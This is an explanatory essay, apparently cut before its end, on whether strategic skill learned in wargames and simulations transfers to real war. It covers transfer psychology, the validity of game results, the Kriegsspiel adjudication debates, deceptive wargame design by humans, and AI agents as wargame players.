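# Can Strategic Skill Learned in Simulations and Wargames Transfer to Real Conflict?

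## What would it mean for wargame skill to transfer to war?

Wargaming is the practice of fighting an imaginary war, or part of one, with maps, counters or computers instead of troops. Its modern form began in early nineteenth-century Prussia, where Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son devised rules for moving forces across a map and called the game Kriegsspiel, German for wargame. The Chief of the Prussian General Staff saw a demonstration in 1824 and introduced the game to the army (UK Ministry of Defence, *Wargaming Handbook*, 2017). Most other armed forces later adopted some version of it for training and planning.

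Researchers now put AI agents into similar games to train them or to test how well they make strategic decisions. Whether the players are humans or AI agents, people run these games for a purpose beyond the game itself. A player who wins has shown that they can win that game. Whether that ability helps in a real war is a question about transfer, which means using a skill in a different setting from the one where it was learned.

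### Wargames, exercises and combat simulations

Bae (2022) acknowledges in *Forging Wargamers* that practitioners still argue over what counts as a wargame, and adopts a definition by the American analyst Peter Perla. Robert Rubel, then chair of the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, gives an earlier version in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006). Under this definition, a wargame is a model or simulation of warfare "whose operation does not involve the activities of actual military forces". The decisions of players on opposing sides affect the sequence of events, and events affect their decisions in turn.

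In May 2022, for example, the US Navy ran a wargame about supplying a fleet while an enemy tries to stop the supplies. More than 200 people from over 40 organisations took part, according to *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

An exercise is a rehearsal with real troops, ships, aircraft or staffs. Between the world wars, the US Navy held exercises called Fleet Problems, in which it tested things such as the accuracy of air attacks. The UK Ministry of Defence calls such exercises "live wargames", but Perla's definition of a wargame excludes them because real forces moved.

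A combat simulation is a computer model that calculates the results of fighting, and it may run without players. Rubel does not count such a program as a wargame, though players and umpires may use one. NAVSEA, the Navy's ship and weapons command, reported that during one Naval War College game, analysts at a Navy laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, worked through 30 to 40 scenarios under time pressure so that the umpires could decide what had happened. Analysts can run a simulation thousands of times and study the spread of outcomes, whereas most wargames are played once.

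An article in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, describes Perla's "cycle of research", in which wargames, exercises and analysis, together with history and real operations, inform one another. If he was right, it is a little odd to judge anyone's ability in war by a wargame alone.

Perla's older definition of a wargame refers to "players", which could include machines. His 2016 version, which Bae adopts, refers to people making decisions, so a match between two AI agents would not qualify as a wargame.

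Military planners sort decisions by level. Tactical decisions concern a single fight, such as where to place anti-tank missiles along a riverbank. Operational decisions join fights into a campaign, such as which crossings to defend, in what order, and whose fuel to use. Strategic decisions settle whether to fight, what the war is for, what the state will commit to it, and when to stop. US doctrine sets no firm boundaries between the levels, but some are much easier to model than others. Rubel considers the physical effects of battle reasonably predictable, but argues that the effects of military action on populations and national leaders are hard to assess even in a real war, and doubly hard in a game. A wargame player credited with "strategic skill" may therefore have made no strategic decisions, only campaign moves in a war whose aims the designers had fixed.

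### What might carry over

Suppose a brigade commander, Colonel Reyes, spends a year playing a wargame in which she must hold a river against a larger armoured force. She wins most of her games, and later she defends a real river. Someone who says her wargame skill "transferred" might mean that she learned something in the game that made her better in the war. They might instead mean that her score was a good predictor of how she would do in the war, or that she behaved in the war as she had in the game, for instance by attacking early or keeping a large reserve. These claims are often true together, but any one of them can be true while the others are false.

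Suppose Reyes learned from the game how to calculate when an attacker will run short of fuel, and in the war she uses that calculation to time her counterattack. She would not have done this without the game, so the skill transferred. Her score in the game would not have predicted this, though, because every officer on the course learned the same calculation, and the top scorers were the ones who had memorised the game's combat tables. Her behaviour did not transfer, because she gambled freely in the game but does not gamble with real soldiers.

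In another version of the story, Reyes comes to the game after fifteen years of distinguished command and learns nothing from playing it. The judgement that serves her in the field also wins her games, so a promotion board that relied on game scores would choose well. Her score predicts her performance in war even though no skill transferred from the game. She may again be cautious in the field and play very differently in the game.

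In another version, Reyes is aggressive by temperament. She attacks early in the game, where the scenario stops at the riverbank and boldness scores well. She also attacks early in the war, but the enemy falls back and she outruns her supplies. Her aggression carries over fully from the game to the war, but her score misleads her superiors and nothing she learned in the game helps her.

To show that wargame skill carries over to war, researchers have to compare people who trained in the game with similar people who did not, and measure both groups outside the game. The claim is that training raises average performance in war. To show that game scores predict performance in war, researchers don't need an untrained group, only evidence that players with higher scores tend to perform better in war. To show that people behave the same way in both settings, researchers have to observe the same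 choice in each, such as the share of a force held in reserve. A match would not show that the choice was a good one.

There is reason to doubt that people would behave in war as they do in wargames. According to Rubel, players tend to be more aggressive than they would be with real lives at stake. He recalls that the Blue side in Cold War games often lost its amphibious ships by leaving them in exposed positions, with no tactical commander there to protest. This is a practitioner's observation without measurements, but it suggests that a bold player may well be a more careful commander in war.

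### Near and far transfer

Psychologists classify transfer by how much the two settings resemble each other. Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, illustrate near transfer with a mechanic who repairs a new model of car whose engine is much like the old one. Far transfer is between settings that seem remote from each other, such as when a chess player applies the principle of controlling the centre to investment, politics or a military campaign. They warn that "near" and "far" are intuitive labels that don't correspond to a defined scale.

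Far transfer has a poor record. In 1923 the psychologist Edward Thorndike compared students who had taken Latin with students who had not, and found that Latin gave no advantage in other subjects. He concluded that transfer depends on "identical elements" in the two tasks, and that most tasks share too few. Several experiments also found no improvement in general problem-solving from learning to program, though a few others found gains.

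Skill may not transfer between two problems even when they have the same logical structure. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, and researchers have retold it as a story about monsters passing globes to one another. People who have worked on one version usually don't recognise that the other is the same puzzle, but they can use what they know once they are told of the connection.

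Perkins and Salomon explain this mixed record with two mechanisms. In "low road" transfer, a familiar-looking situation triggers well-practised responses, which is how a car driver manages a rented truck. It requires a lot of varied practice and a close resemblance between the old situation and the new one. In "high road" transfer, a person deliberately extracts a principle and looks for other situations where it applies. This can work across very different settings, but it takes time and mental effort that a commander under fire may not be able to spare.

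A single wargame can call for both near and far transfer. Rubel points out that when a staff passes reports and orders through the networks and procedures it would use in war, the command and control is real even though the fighting is simulated. Using those habits in a wartime headquarters is near transfer. Judging whether an enemy government will negotiate after losing a province is far transfer, because it is much less like anything on the map table.

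Habits learned in one setting can also hurt performance in another, which psychologists call negative transfer. Perkins and Salomon consider it a minor problem for schools, because learners correct for it as they gain experience. A commander who learned a bad habit in a wargame may lose the brigade before gaining enough experience to correct it.

*When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), a review of a century of research, sets out nine dimensions along which transfer can vary. It concludes that estimating one effect size for all far transfer, meaning transfer to very different contexts, is misguided. The review found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but for many key questions nobody had tested the conditions that matter. We therefore can't answer whether wargame skill transfers to war without specifying the skill, the game and the task in war.

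### What a score measures

Two terms from testing theory help with the claim about prediction. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. External validity is how far a finding from the test holds outside it.

A test can have construct validity without external validity, or the reverse. Suppose a computerised wargame is meant to test strategic judgement, but the winner is usually whoever types orders fastest, so its construct validity is poor. If real headquarters use the same terminals, the fast typists may do better there too, and the finding that Reyes beats her rival would hold outside the game. Conversely, a game might measure judgement about supplies very well and still be no guide to a war that depends on whether the troops will fight.

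Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has seen language models improve quickly at a game while still falling short at real work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game, to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. The same newsletter reported that six models, tested on 11 realistic tasks drawn from Epoch's own work, could not yet do the staff's jobs. Hong (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

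*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) attributes part of the gap to benchmarks often containing only tasks that are easy to grade, and to developers sometimes training models to the test. The gap is a matter of degree, since the leading models in that first round still scored 65% on average. Office work is very different from war, but a commander's decisions are at least as hard to grade as a research article.

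### Why war is a hard place to carry a skill

Unlike a chess player, who can choose only from the legal moves, a defender in a war can flood a valley, bribe a garrison or leak a recording, even if no one listed the option beforehand. The participants can also change, as when a neighbouring country joins in, a militia switches sides or a foreign supplier stops sending ammunition. Rubel uses the term structural indeterminacy for this kind of uncertainty, where it is unclear even which actors and causes belong in the problem.

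Governments' aims can change during a war. A government that went to war for a province may settle for a ceasefire once its losses exceed what the province is worth to it, and a battle that seemed successful at the time can seem wasteful a few months later.

Every wargame also has an end point or a set of victory conditions, so, as Rubel observes, players have no "tomorrow" to provide for after the last move. A real army that wins by firing all its missiles has none left for the next fight, and one that wins by shelling a city it must then govern has to deal with the damage.

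A wartime enemy also studies you, as a chess opponent does, but isn't bound by the rules of a game. They can watch your exercises, read your doctrine and choose a kind of fight in which the strengths you rehearsed matter little.

Some parts of war are much less open than this. Whether a radar detects a ship at a given range is a statistical question that a simulation can handle well. Some wargames are also closer to war than others. When an umpire decides the results, rather than fixed rules, players can try moves that the rules don't list. Human opponents also study each other in any format.

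### Two kinds of AI player

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives a description of the situation, chooses an action and gets a reward, a number the designers define, such as 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that links situations to actions, to raise the expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗrₜ]. Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent may play millions of games, often against copies of itself. Developers usually test it by counting its wins against people or other programs in the same simulator.

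A language-model agent is a large language model set up to choose actions over many steps, often with tools and a memory. In a stage called pretraining, developers train the model to predict text from a very large body of writing, and then they refine it. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of one such model, names pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (work to make a model behave as intended) as the model's foundations. Tests often give the agent tasks to complete. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task.

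In a typical wargame test of a language-model agent, researchers describe the situation in words, the model writes its orders, and an umpire or a program returns the results. The model's score can depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, time and training that researchers use to get its best performance.

The question of transfer differs between reinforcement-learning agents and language-model agents. A reinforcement-learning agent may have learned everything it can do inside one simulator, and it is unclear whether any of those skills would work outside it. A language-model agent may never have trained on the wargame it is playing, in which case its play already depends on transfer from text and other tasks. Researchers then use the game mainly to measure the agent, and they need to know whether its score, or its restraint, indicates how it would act elsewhere.

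## What can a wargame validly tell us about war?

In his 1991 dissertation, John Hanley, an American wargaming specialist, sorted questions about war by their "indeterminacy", meaning what we don't know about the starting situation or the effects of our actions. Some questions can be answered with a calculator, while others depend on things nobody has thought to ask about. Rubel bases an account of wargaming on Hanley's five-level scale.

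The simplest military problems have no unknowns, so a wargame can't improve on calculating the answer. If Colonel Reyes wants to bridge a river 120 metres wide with pontoon sections 6 metres long, she can divide 120 by 6 to find that she needs 20 sections.

Statistical indeterminacy means that we don't know the starting situation but do know the odds. Rubel's example is a submarine hunt in which the searchers know from intelligence how likely the submarine is to be in a particular area of ocean, and plan accordingly. With stochastic indeterminacy, we may know the starting situation, but chance affects the results of our actions. If each missile independently has a 70% chance of hitting a ship, two missiles will both miss 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3).

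Strategic indeterminacy comes from an opponent's choices. Suppose Reyes can defend only one of two equally valuable crossings, and the attacker can try only one. The attack succeeds if she has left that crossing undefended and fails otherwise. According to game theory, the mathematics of such choices, each side should pick at random with equal chances, because the other side could exploit any habit. The attacker then gets across half the time. This solution works only because the example fixes who is playing, what they can do and what they want.

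When nobody can specify those things, the problem has structural indeterminacy. The town behind Reyes might riot, for example, and her staff can't give odds for a riot they haven't thought of. Hanley describes wargaming as a weakly structured tool for weakly structured problems, and Rubel agrees that some problems of war are so poorly defined that only a game will clarify them.

### Checking a model against the world

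Validating a model means checking that its results agree with the real world. Elizabeth Bartels, then an analyst at the research organisation RAND, explains in *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016) that validation suits physical questions, such as how often a gun can fire or how fast a tank can cross rough ground. Engineers can drive the tank over the same field 50 times and compare its speed with the model's. If the speeds differ, they correct the model and repeat the test.

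Bartels points out that human decisions depend on many details of context, personality and experience, which makes validation much harder. Nobody can put an enemy president through the same crisis 50 times, and for games set in the future there may be no data because the weapons and opponents don't exist yet. People, unlike tanks, also react to predictions about them. For example, a general who learns that the other side expects an attack in the north may attack in the south.

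Researchers can still partly check a wargame, for example by comparing players' choices with what officials did in past crises, and distrust it if the two differ greatly. But a close match with one crisis only weakly supports a claim about a different leader in another crisis.

Large computer models of combat also have problems, even where they deal mostly with physics. In an essay for *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson et al., 2017), Hanley estimates a model's overall error by multiplying the typical error in one variable by the square root of the number of variables. By this estimate, a simulation with 5,000 random variables, each about 10% off, is accurate only to within a factor of about seven (0.1 × √5000 ≈ 7). Adding detail can therefore make a model less accurate. Hanley also cites comparisons by Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain, in which results from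 structured exercises differed from combat data by factors of three, five, seven or more.

### How a game can help without forecasting

Rubel calls the knowledge from a wargame "indicative". At its best, a game shows what could happen in a war and which causes might lead to which effects. It doesn't forecast what will happen, because war depends on many small accidents that no commander controls. Players learn mainly by seeing relationships they would otherwise have missed, such as how long a reserve will take to arrive once the nearest bridge is down.

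Many wargamers say flatly that games don't predict. But a commander makes decisions based on what she expects to happen as a result. If she can learn nothing about the future from a game, it is hard to see how it could improve her decisions.

Rubel argues that games do predict in a limited sense. If decisions affect how a war goes at all, some are better than others, and a commander who knows the possible consequences of her options will choose better than one who is guessing. Her knowledge is predictive "to that extent", though she may still choose well and lose through bad luck.

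Suppose that in Reyes's game the Red player crosses at a ford her staff had marked as impassable, and captures her guns from behind. She learns that her plan fails if the ford is passable and the enemy finds out, but not how likely the enemy is to cross there. She can still improve her plan by sending an engineer to measure the depth of the water and moving a company to cover the ford.

This is a good answer, but what Reyes learned helps only if the cause and effect in the game also exist in the war. The game can't confirm that, so someone has to check it another way. An engineer can do this for a ford, but if the game suggests that the enemy government will ask for peace after losing a province, there may be nobody who can check.

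Some findings need very little checking. Rubel recalls a homeland security game in which a state emergency agency discovered that federal help would come only if the agency formally requested it, a federal rule that also applied outside the game.

### Game artifacts

Players can also learn false lessons from a game. A game artifact is a result that comes from a defect or convention of the game and has no counterpart in the conflict. *Wargame Pathologies* (2019), by CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, divides a game into ten elements, including the scenario, database, models, players and analysis, so that designers can examine each as a possible source of failure.

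Some artifacts come from clerical or software errors. An umpire might look up a battle in the wrong weapons-effects table, so that every later decision rests on the wrong result. Or a software fault might display a Red unit far from its true position, and Blue moves against it. Rubel does not excuse such errors as the fog of war, although real commanders also get bad information. When designers show players only what their scouts could see, the players' mistakes resemble those of real commanders, whereas a software fault can mislead players in ways the designers never considered.

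Dice can also produce artifacts. In a board game at the Naval War College, a small Red force badly damaged a larger Blue fleet through lucky rolls. Red needed a one or a two on a ten-sided die to score a hit, and it rolled five hits in a row, which has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of happening. The Blue player complained that it was "a dice game, not a capabilities game". Analysts would have recognised the result as a fluke if the game had been played a thousand times, but most wargames are played only once. Designers can replace the dice with a fixed result for each ratio of strengths, though this also removes luck and human error from the simulated fighting.

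Players are bolder than real commanders and don't have to live with what would happen after the last move, and these problems are harder to correct. Umpires rarely record when a player has exposed something a real commander would have protected, so analysts can't discount the result later. Designers can reduce the problem, for instance by keeping the time of the last move secret, but players will still know that nobody is going to die.

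Umpires sometimes forbid Red to do something sensible because it would spoil the event. If Red is not allowed to mine a harbour, Blue's landing may go smoothly, and nobody learns how mines would have affected it. The restriction can also damage the rest of the game, because a wargame depends on both sides making the best decisions they can, and Rubel warns that frustrated Red players may stop trying.

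### The 2000 Global War Game

In August 2000 the Naval War College held its annual Global War Game, with about 600 players and guests. The game was about network-centric operations, in which all parts of a force share information over a network so they can act faster than the enemy. Watman, who chaired the college's wargaming department, describes the game in *Global 2000* (2001).

The scenario was set in 2010. Red planned a surprise attack on Brown, an ally of Blue, under cover of a yearly exercise. Blue watched Red's forces with a grid of sensors. As the signs of an attack multiplied, Blue's national leadership authorised large strikes before Red had attacked Brown. Red still seized part of Brown and hit Blue's ships and aircraft, but it never recovered from the disruption. The controllers stopped play when Blue was about to retake the ground.

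According to Rubel, who watched the game, the college's report glowingly endorsed fast, networked command. He thinks the game could not support that endorsement. A small group of experts played the national leadership and made quick, aggressive decisions under pressure from the game's directors. A real president might have spent days consulting allies before ordering a first strike, and Blue's commanders could then have lost the head start that won them the game.

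Watman agrees that the leadership was unrealistic, but explains that the designers intended it. They removed almost all political limits as a "laboratory condition", to see what networked forces would do at full speed. They knew that a realistic leadership would have slowed events and probably approved fewer kinds of target. This was a sensible way for the college to learn how a networked staff works at full speed, but it couldn't show whether real leaders would let it go that fast. Watman also warns against drawing broad conclusions from one set of players in one scenario.

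The game also produced evidence that didn't depend on imaginary politics, and this evidence was less favorable to the theory. The players used a real computer network and saturated it with large files and graphics within an hour. Anyone could edit and repost a message, so players soon couldn't tell which version of an order was authoritative. Watman concluded that networked command would need its own doctrine, with limits on who could post and edit. The players' poor preparation may explain some of these problems.

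Giving the national leadership more freedom would have been difficult. Rubel notes that few games include detailed play at both the strategic and operational levels, partly because leaders who can delay or negotiate tend to disrupt the battle the sponsor wants to study. CNA's *Wargaming Strategic Linkage* (2019) reports that the college had no established method for linking the levels of war in one game.

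Designers can't use a wargame to study political decisions they have fixed in advance. In *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, Heath (2023) applies this point to a game that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran 22 times. The designers assumed that China had committed to invading and that the United States had decided to intervene. Those assumptions are reasonable for estimating how many ships each side would lose, but they prevent the game from showing whether a threat could deter China from invading.

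Heath adds that designers usually insert a crisis into present-day relations between the two countries, which leaves most of the countries' reasons for keeping the peace in place. Heath would model the scenario on great powers that did go to war, while admitting that past wars are an imperfect guide. Rubel instead suggests writing down assumptions about the enemy's leaders, judging every move strictly by those assumptions, and then playing again with different ones. Players could learn how each kind of enemy might respond to an offensive, though they still wouldn't know which kind they faced.

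### Games that deceive their sponsors

The errors described so far were unintentional, but a wargame can also be designed to deceive. In October 2017 a working group of the Military Operations Research Society, a professional body for defence analysts, considered games that mislead the people who pay for them. Downes-Martin and colleagues define a "malign" wargame as one that appears valid and deceives a decision-maker into choosing badly. One of the group's two teams worked out how to build such a game.

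They would let the sponsor lead the Blue team and put advocates of the new weapon among the umpires. They would leave electronic warfare out of a game about missile targeting, or limit the number of turns so that an awkward problem never had time to appear. They would settle battles with computer models that nobody else could inspect, and drop inconvenient episodes from the final report. The group thought that some people who do such things sincerely believe they are right and want to keep out anything that might suggest otherwise.

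Downes-Martin and colleagues took their warning signs of deception from the physicist David Goodstein's work on scientific fraud. Goodstein found that in nearly all cases the culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly. The group sees all three conditions in wargaming, but considers them a reason for precautions, not proof of deception. It relied on its members' experience and did not estimate how many games have deceived anyone.

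Its working definition of a valid game requires objectives that suit a game, play that follows the design, honest and complete reporting, and a sponsor who accepts the game as valid. That last condition can't help to expose a deceptive game, since such a game succeeds when the sponsor accepts it.

The group's remedies are more useful, and most of them take control away from people with a stake in the result. An independent board would review the assumptions, the data and the umpires' decisions. Sponsors could play Red but not Blue, and Blue would have to be able to lose. Bartels also wants designers to explain any change they make to the rules during play. Critics say designers did not do this in Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military experiment.

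### One game or many?

It is hard to tell whether the result of a single game is a lesson or an accident. Wargamers disagree about how far repeated, controlled games would help. Rubel accepts that simple games, run many times, can yield valid statistics about command and control, but he denies that games can prove anything about war in general.

In *Wargames & the Scientific Method*, Murphy (2017), a US Air Force officer and mathematician, finds this too strict. Murphy replies that experiments in any field supply evidence for researchers to weigh with other evidence, and that they never supply final proof. Political scientists already test theories with case studies that differ in time, place and participants. If those count as evidence, Murphy argues, wargames should too.

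Murphy is right about proof, but a case study examines a real war, even if the records are poor, while a game examines a designer's model of one. Suppose an attacker's true average losses are θ, and researchers use a game to estimate them. If the game's design adds a constant error b, the average of n independent plays will centre on θ + b, with a random error of about σ/√n, where σ is the typical spread between plays. Playing 25 times instead of once cuts the random error to a fifth but has no effect on b.

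Repetition is more useful for comparing two versions of the same game. To find out whether quick political decisions won the 2000 game for Blue, researchers could randomly assign groups of players to a quick national leadership or a slow one and keep everything else the same. They would need enough groups to tell a real difference from luck. If Blue won more often with the quick leadership, they could attribute the extra wins to speed. They would still need a separate reason to expect the same effect with real leaders and a real enemy.

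Counting results across unrelated games is much less sound. Rubel describes a military organisation that gave a finding more weight the more often it came up. These findings were mostly the opinions of senior experts, and they recurred because the same experts attended game after game. Rubel would instead collect different lessons from different games, such as a flaw in the control of air support from one and a shortage of weapons from another, and ignore how often each appeared.

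Hanley argues that even a single game can be informative. Players discuss the options at every move, so they consider many more courses of action than they play, and they can discover in one session that a plan is unworkable. He also doubts that repeatability makes a model more realistic, since no war has ever repeated itself. Bartels thinks games are most useful early on, when nobody is sure what the problem is, and that analysts should then test the resulting ideas by other means. Perla, whom Murphy quotes, believes that playing gives people a deeper understanding of war than anything short of combat.

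Experimenters also run short of players. People play a game differently the second time, so each repetition may need a new group. A game as elaborate as Global 2000 needs hundreds of people, and Watman notes that the college could hold one only once a year. Researchers who want many repetitions must therefore use smaller, simpler games, and each omission is another way the game may differ from a war.

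## Do fixed rules or an umpire's judgement bring a game closer to war?

When Colonel Reyes orders a counterattack in a wargame, there is no real fighting to settle the result, so the game needs a way to decide what her order achieves. Wargamers call this adjudication. In a rule-bound, or rigid, game, fixed rules and tables determine the result, often with dice. In a free-form, or free, game, players may try anything plausible and an umpire judges what happens. The Prussian army tried both in the nineteenth century, and its officers raised many of the arguments wargamers still have.

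### The game of 1824

The elder Reisswitz's game used a large board with movable terrain tiles. His son replaced the board with a topographical map at a scale of 1:8,000, or 12.5 centimetres to the kilometre. Painted blocks represented the troops and showed, at the same scale, how much ground each formation would occupy.

Two teams of officers played against each other by writing orders, as they would in the field, and handing them to an umpire. The umpire moved the blocks representing their troops as he thought real troops would have carried out those orders. Each turn stood for two minutes. The umpire placed a unit on the map only when both sides could have seen it, and he could delay or lose messages.

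When units fought, the umpire rolled specially made dice. Their faces gave the losses from different kinds of fire and the results of hand-to-hand fights at even odds, 3:2, 3:1 or 4:1. He tracked losses with pins on a printed table. A squadron of 90 cavalrymen, for example, could absorb 60 points of damage. If it lost 10 points, he moved its pin ten dots down a column, and he took the squadron off the map when the pin reached the sixtieth dot.

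Much in this game depended on the umpire, although later officers called it rigid. Schuurman (2017), in *Models of war 1770–1830*, argues that early designers all had to trade realism against playability, because realistic details added rules to learn. The Reisswitzes kept their rulebooks fairly short by leaving many of the complications to the umpire, who could forbid absurd moves that the rules didn't cover.

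### The revolt against the tables

The game became well established in the Prussian army only around 1860. Interest rose steeply after the victories over Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, and so did dissatisfaction with the rules. Schuurman (2019), in *A Game of Contexts*, finds the most systematic criticism in an 1873 book by Jakob Meckel, a lieutenant who had fought in France. Meckel complained that the rules tied umpires to a mechanical routine instead of letting them teach players about tactics, as he thought they should. He also thought that calculating losses in detail slowed the game without making its results much more realistic.

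Meckel kept the dice and tables but let the umpire choose the odds at each stage of a fight. Schuurman doubts that this made play faster, since the umpire now had to consult the tables several times during one attack.

Julius von Verdy du Vernois, who had headed the General Staff's intelligence section during the war with France, went further in 1876. He based his game on the staff ride, an exercise in which officers travelled over real ground and gave orders to imaginary troops. Verdy moved the exercise onto a map and dropped the detailed rules, tables and dice. The umpire decided every fight as he saw fit, but had to give his reasons in the discussion afterwards. This became known as free Kriegsspiel.

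Historians disagree about how far free Kriegsspiel replaced the older game. Schuurman reports that most later German wargames were free. Henning (2021), in *"Game on!" A research project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel*, collected 18 Prussian rulesets published between 1824 and 1903 and found that only one used no dice, while another left the choice to the umpire. These rulesets are evidence that dice remained in use, but we can't tell from them how many officers played without dice, because an umpire who plays without rules hardly needs a rulebook. Verdy's own book, for example, isn't in Henning's collection. It describes one imaginary game from start to finish and offers no manual.

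### One attack, decided three ways

Meckel gave the example of three Red platoons attacking two Blue platoons dug in beyond open ground. Suppose each platoon has 60 men, so Red has 180 and Blue has 120. The tables in this example are invented and simpler than the Prussian ones.

With a table and dice, the umpire rolls a six-sided die for each of the three volleys that Blue fires as Red crosses the field. Red loses 10 men on a 1 or 2, 20 on a 3 or 4, and 30 on a 5 or 6. He rolls a 3, a 2 and a 6, so Red loses 20 + 10 + 30 = 60 men, a third of its force. Red reaches the trench with 120 men against Blue's 120. Under the table's rules, an attacker with equal numbers wins on a 4 or more, a 50% chance. The umpire rolls a 5, so Red takes the trench.

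Meckel thought such results completely unrealistic, because Red's morale would have suffered long before a third of the men had fallen. In his version, the umpire stops after each volley, considers the state of the troops and picks the odds. With the same losses, the umpire might require Red to roll a 4 or more to press on after the first volley, a 5 or more after the second, and a 6 to take the trench. Red's chance of taking the trench is then 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/36, or about 3%.

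Verdy's umpire decides the result without rolling dice. He reads Red's order, notes that the attackers have neither cover nor artillery support, and announces that they have gone to ground 100 paces short of the trench. Afterwards he explains his reasoning to the Red player, and perhaps adds that a night attack would have had a better chance.

If Meckel was right about morale, 3% is much more realistic than 50%. But the 3% depends on the umpire's opinion of Red's infantry. An umpire who thought them steadier, and required a roll of 4 or more at each of the three stages, would have given Red a chance of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, more than four times as high. A designer could also have corrected the original table by adding penalties for heavy losses and for attacking a trench. Meckel's example is therefore a stronger argument against that table than against tables in general.

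### Chance in a game played once

Designers were arguing about dice before the younger Reisswitz published his game. Schuurman credits a designer named Opiz with introducing them. Opiz held in 1806 that nobody could imitate war without chance. Another designer, Aretin, complained in 1830 that one throw could ruin the cleverest manoeuvre. The Blue player at the Naval War College who lost to a smaller fleet had much the same complaint.

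In that game, Red had a 0.2 chance of a hit on each roll, so the chance of its five hits in a row, counting only those five rolls, was 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. But a run can begin at many points in a game with 50 such rolls, so the chance of at least one run of five hits is about 1.2%. A college that plays a hundred such games should expect about one to include a run like this, and the officers in that game may leave with a false lesson about small fleets.

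Rubel thinks real accidents and blunders would combine this badly far less often than dice do. He gives no figures, and the opposite may be true when failures share a cause. Dice rolls are independent, but a single breakdown of Blue's radar could let all five missiles through. If a breakdown happened on one day in a hundred and always let all five through, the chance of five hits would be at least 1%, about 30 times the dice figure.

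Dice can also stand in for human skill. Rubel imagines a missile that hits 80% of the time even though its machinery works 99% of the time. The 19-point gap represents things like operator mistakes and clever manoeuvring by the target. When such a roll goes badly, players are penalised for an imaginary sailor's mistakes, and the effect of their own decisions becomes harder to see.

An umpire can overrule a freak result, which is an advantage in a game that people will play only once. But the umpire may also overrule results that are merely unwelcome.

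### Can either kind of game show who would win?

Rubel argues that only a rule-bound game can help show who would win. The players make decisions, the rules determine the results, and nobody steers the game towards a particular ending. If the rules represent combat well, analysts can treat the game as artificial military history and work back from the outcome to its causes.

In a free-form game, the people in charge may need a certain situation to arise by a certain time. They decide where the next move has to end, then work out what must have happened since the last one. Rubel gives the hypothetical example of a command-and-control game in which the umpires sink several ships of a new class to see how headquarters handles the reports. An analyst who took those losses as evidence that the ships were fragile would be badly mistaken. Rubel still values free-form games for discovery, such as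 finding a flaw in a plan.

This is a strong argument against trusting the outcome of a game that umpires have steered. But an umpire can also judge each fight honestly, with no ending in mind. The outcome is then as reliable as the umpire's judgement, just as a rule-bound game's outcome is as reliable as its tables. Rubel's condition is that the rules represent combat well, and Meckel thought the Prussian tables did not.

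Games with fixed rules also exclude moves that the designers didn't foresee, while an umpire could allow them. Researchers who test language models face a similar choice between offering a menu of moves and letting the model write its own.

### Mastering the rules and trusting the umpire

Players can win a rule-bound game by studying the rules instead of the enemy. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)* reports that as Kriegsspiel became more competitive, many players exploited the rules to win and lost sight of tactical reality.

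The International Kriegsspiel Society's *Rules*, written for present-day hobbyists, recommend that players not read the rules and leave the calculations to umpires. This probably works well for people who play occasionally, but a reinforcement-learning agent could still learn how the umpires' tables work from the results of millions of games.

In a free-form game, players have to trust the umpire. According to the Naval Postgraduate School, free Kriegsspiel worked well while the umpires were veterans of the wars of the 1860s and 1870s. Their successors had less credibility, and an umpire might give way when a player outranked him. Schuurman writes that people at the time had already warned that the free game needed very good umpires and that regimental officers might be better off with the rule-bound one.

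Experience can also mislead an umpire when weapons have changed, since a veteran of 1870 knew how infantry attacked against the rifles of that time. Tables go out of date too, and Prussian authors kept revising theirs as weapons improved. But anyone can find the assumptions in a table by reading it, while an umpire may not know all of his own.

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) discusses an argument by Stephen Downes-Martin, who led the working group on deceptive wargames. He holds that umpires are the dominant players in a game, because they control what everyone else's moves achieve, and that analysts should study their behaviour as they study the players'. For example, if a sponsor hopes to see a new weapon succeed, a sympathetic umpire can favour it slightly in every ruling without breaking a rule. Wargamers' handbooks recommend recording the reasons for each ruling and changing the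 umpire from time to time, so that others can at least notice a pattern.

### Matrix games

In a matrix game, a player says what she wants to do, what it will achieve and why it should work, and the other players may give reasons why it would fail. The group or an umpire then decides the outcome, often by setting the odds and rolling dice.

Tom Mouat, a British wargamer whose practical guide Epstein draws on, usually has everyone in a professional game estimate the odds. Suppose Reyes argues that engineers can open a dam upstream and flood the ford by dawn, and another player objects that the local authorities will refuse. Five participants independently write down 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 90%, then reveal their estimates together. The median is 50%, so Reyes has an even chance. The average would have been 54%, because the 90% estimate pulls it up. For this reason, Mouat prefers the median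 in groups of fewer than about 20. He also records the spread of the estimates, because disagreement about whether a plan would work is itself a useful finding.

Matrix games are well suited to discovering moves that nobody had considered, but the odds given to each move are no more reliable than the group's knowledge. Having participants write their estimates of the odds independently makes it harder for a senior officer to sway the others, but it doesn't help if they all hold the same mistaken belief. A persuasive player may also get better odds than their plan deserves.

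### Abstraction and nuclear weapons

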